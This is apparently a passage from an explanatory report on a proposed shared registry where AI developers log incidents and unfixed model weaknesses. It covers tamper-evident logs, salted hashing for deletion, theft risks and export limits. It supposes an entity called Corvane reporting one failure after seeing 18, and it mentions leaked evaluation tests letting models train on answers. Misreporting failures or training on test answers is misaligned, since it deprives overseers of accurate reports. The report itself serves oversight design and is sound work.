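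Witnesses also make it harder for the host to show different logs to different readers, because two readers can compare their summaries. The witnesses have to be independent, since a host that controlled all of them could cover up a change. In the draft, disputes and retractions are new records that refer to the original record and never replace it.

The log would preserve a false entry as reliably as a true one. If Corvane reported one failure in March when it had seen 18, every hash and signature would still be valid. The draft acknowledges that its seals show only that content has not changed, not whether it was true. A log also cannot reveal a withdrawal that nobody filed. If the host accepts an entry and then leaves it out, however, the firm can prove the omission with a signed receipt.

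Privacy law may require the host to delete personal data, which is difficult in a permanent log. The host could store the entries separately and put only their hashes in the log. It should add a random string to each entry before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess a short entry and check the guess against the hash. Deleting the entry and its random string would then remove the personal data but leave the hash as evidence that the entry had existed.

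The technology is still immature. The draft describes a working registry for more than 600 AI agents, but as of August 2026 no independent team had rebuilt its verification software from the published description. Reviewers had found flaws that let forged records pass, and the project fixed them.

### What a thief could steal

A registry would collect details of unfixed weaknesses from many leading developers in one place. Someone who broke into the host might therefore learn how to misuse a dozen products, compared with only Tally from a break-in at Corvane. They could also steal the secret tests used to approve repaired systems, and if those tests leaked, developers might unknowingly train models on the answers.

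The host should therefore hold only the information it needs to answer queries and write alerts. A prompt that reliably produces instructions for a weapon can stay on the reporting firm's computers, with only its hash in the registry, and an evaluator who needed the prompt would go to the firm. The host could also keep the link between alerts and company names in a separate system, record every time someone opens an entry, and withhold technical details until the developer has fixed the flaw. But withholding details keeps other developers from checking their own systems for the same flaw, so they should at least get a test that reveals the problem without showing how to exploit it.

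Governments may restrict access too. INPO used to share more with its international partner, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, but according to the NRC, increasingly complex US export controls have limited this in recent years. An American registry host might likewise be legally unable to send some details to a member such as Mistral in France, even if Mistral's system had the same flaw.
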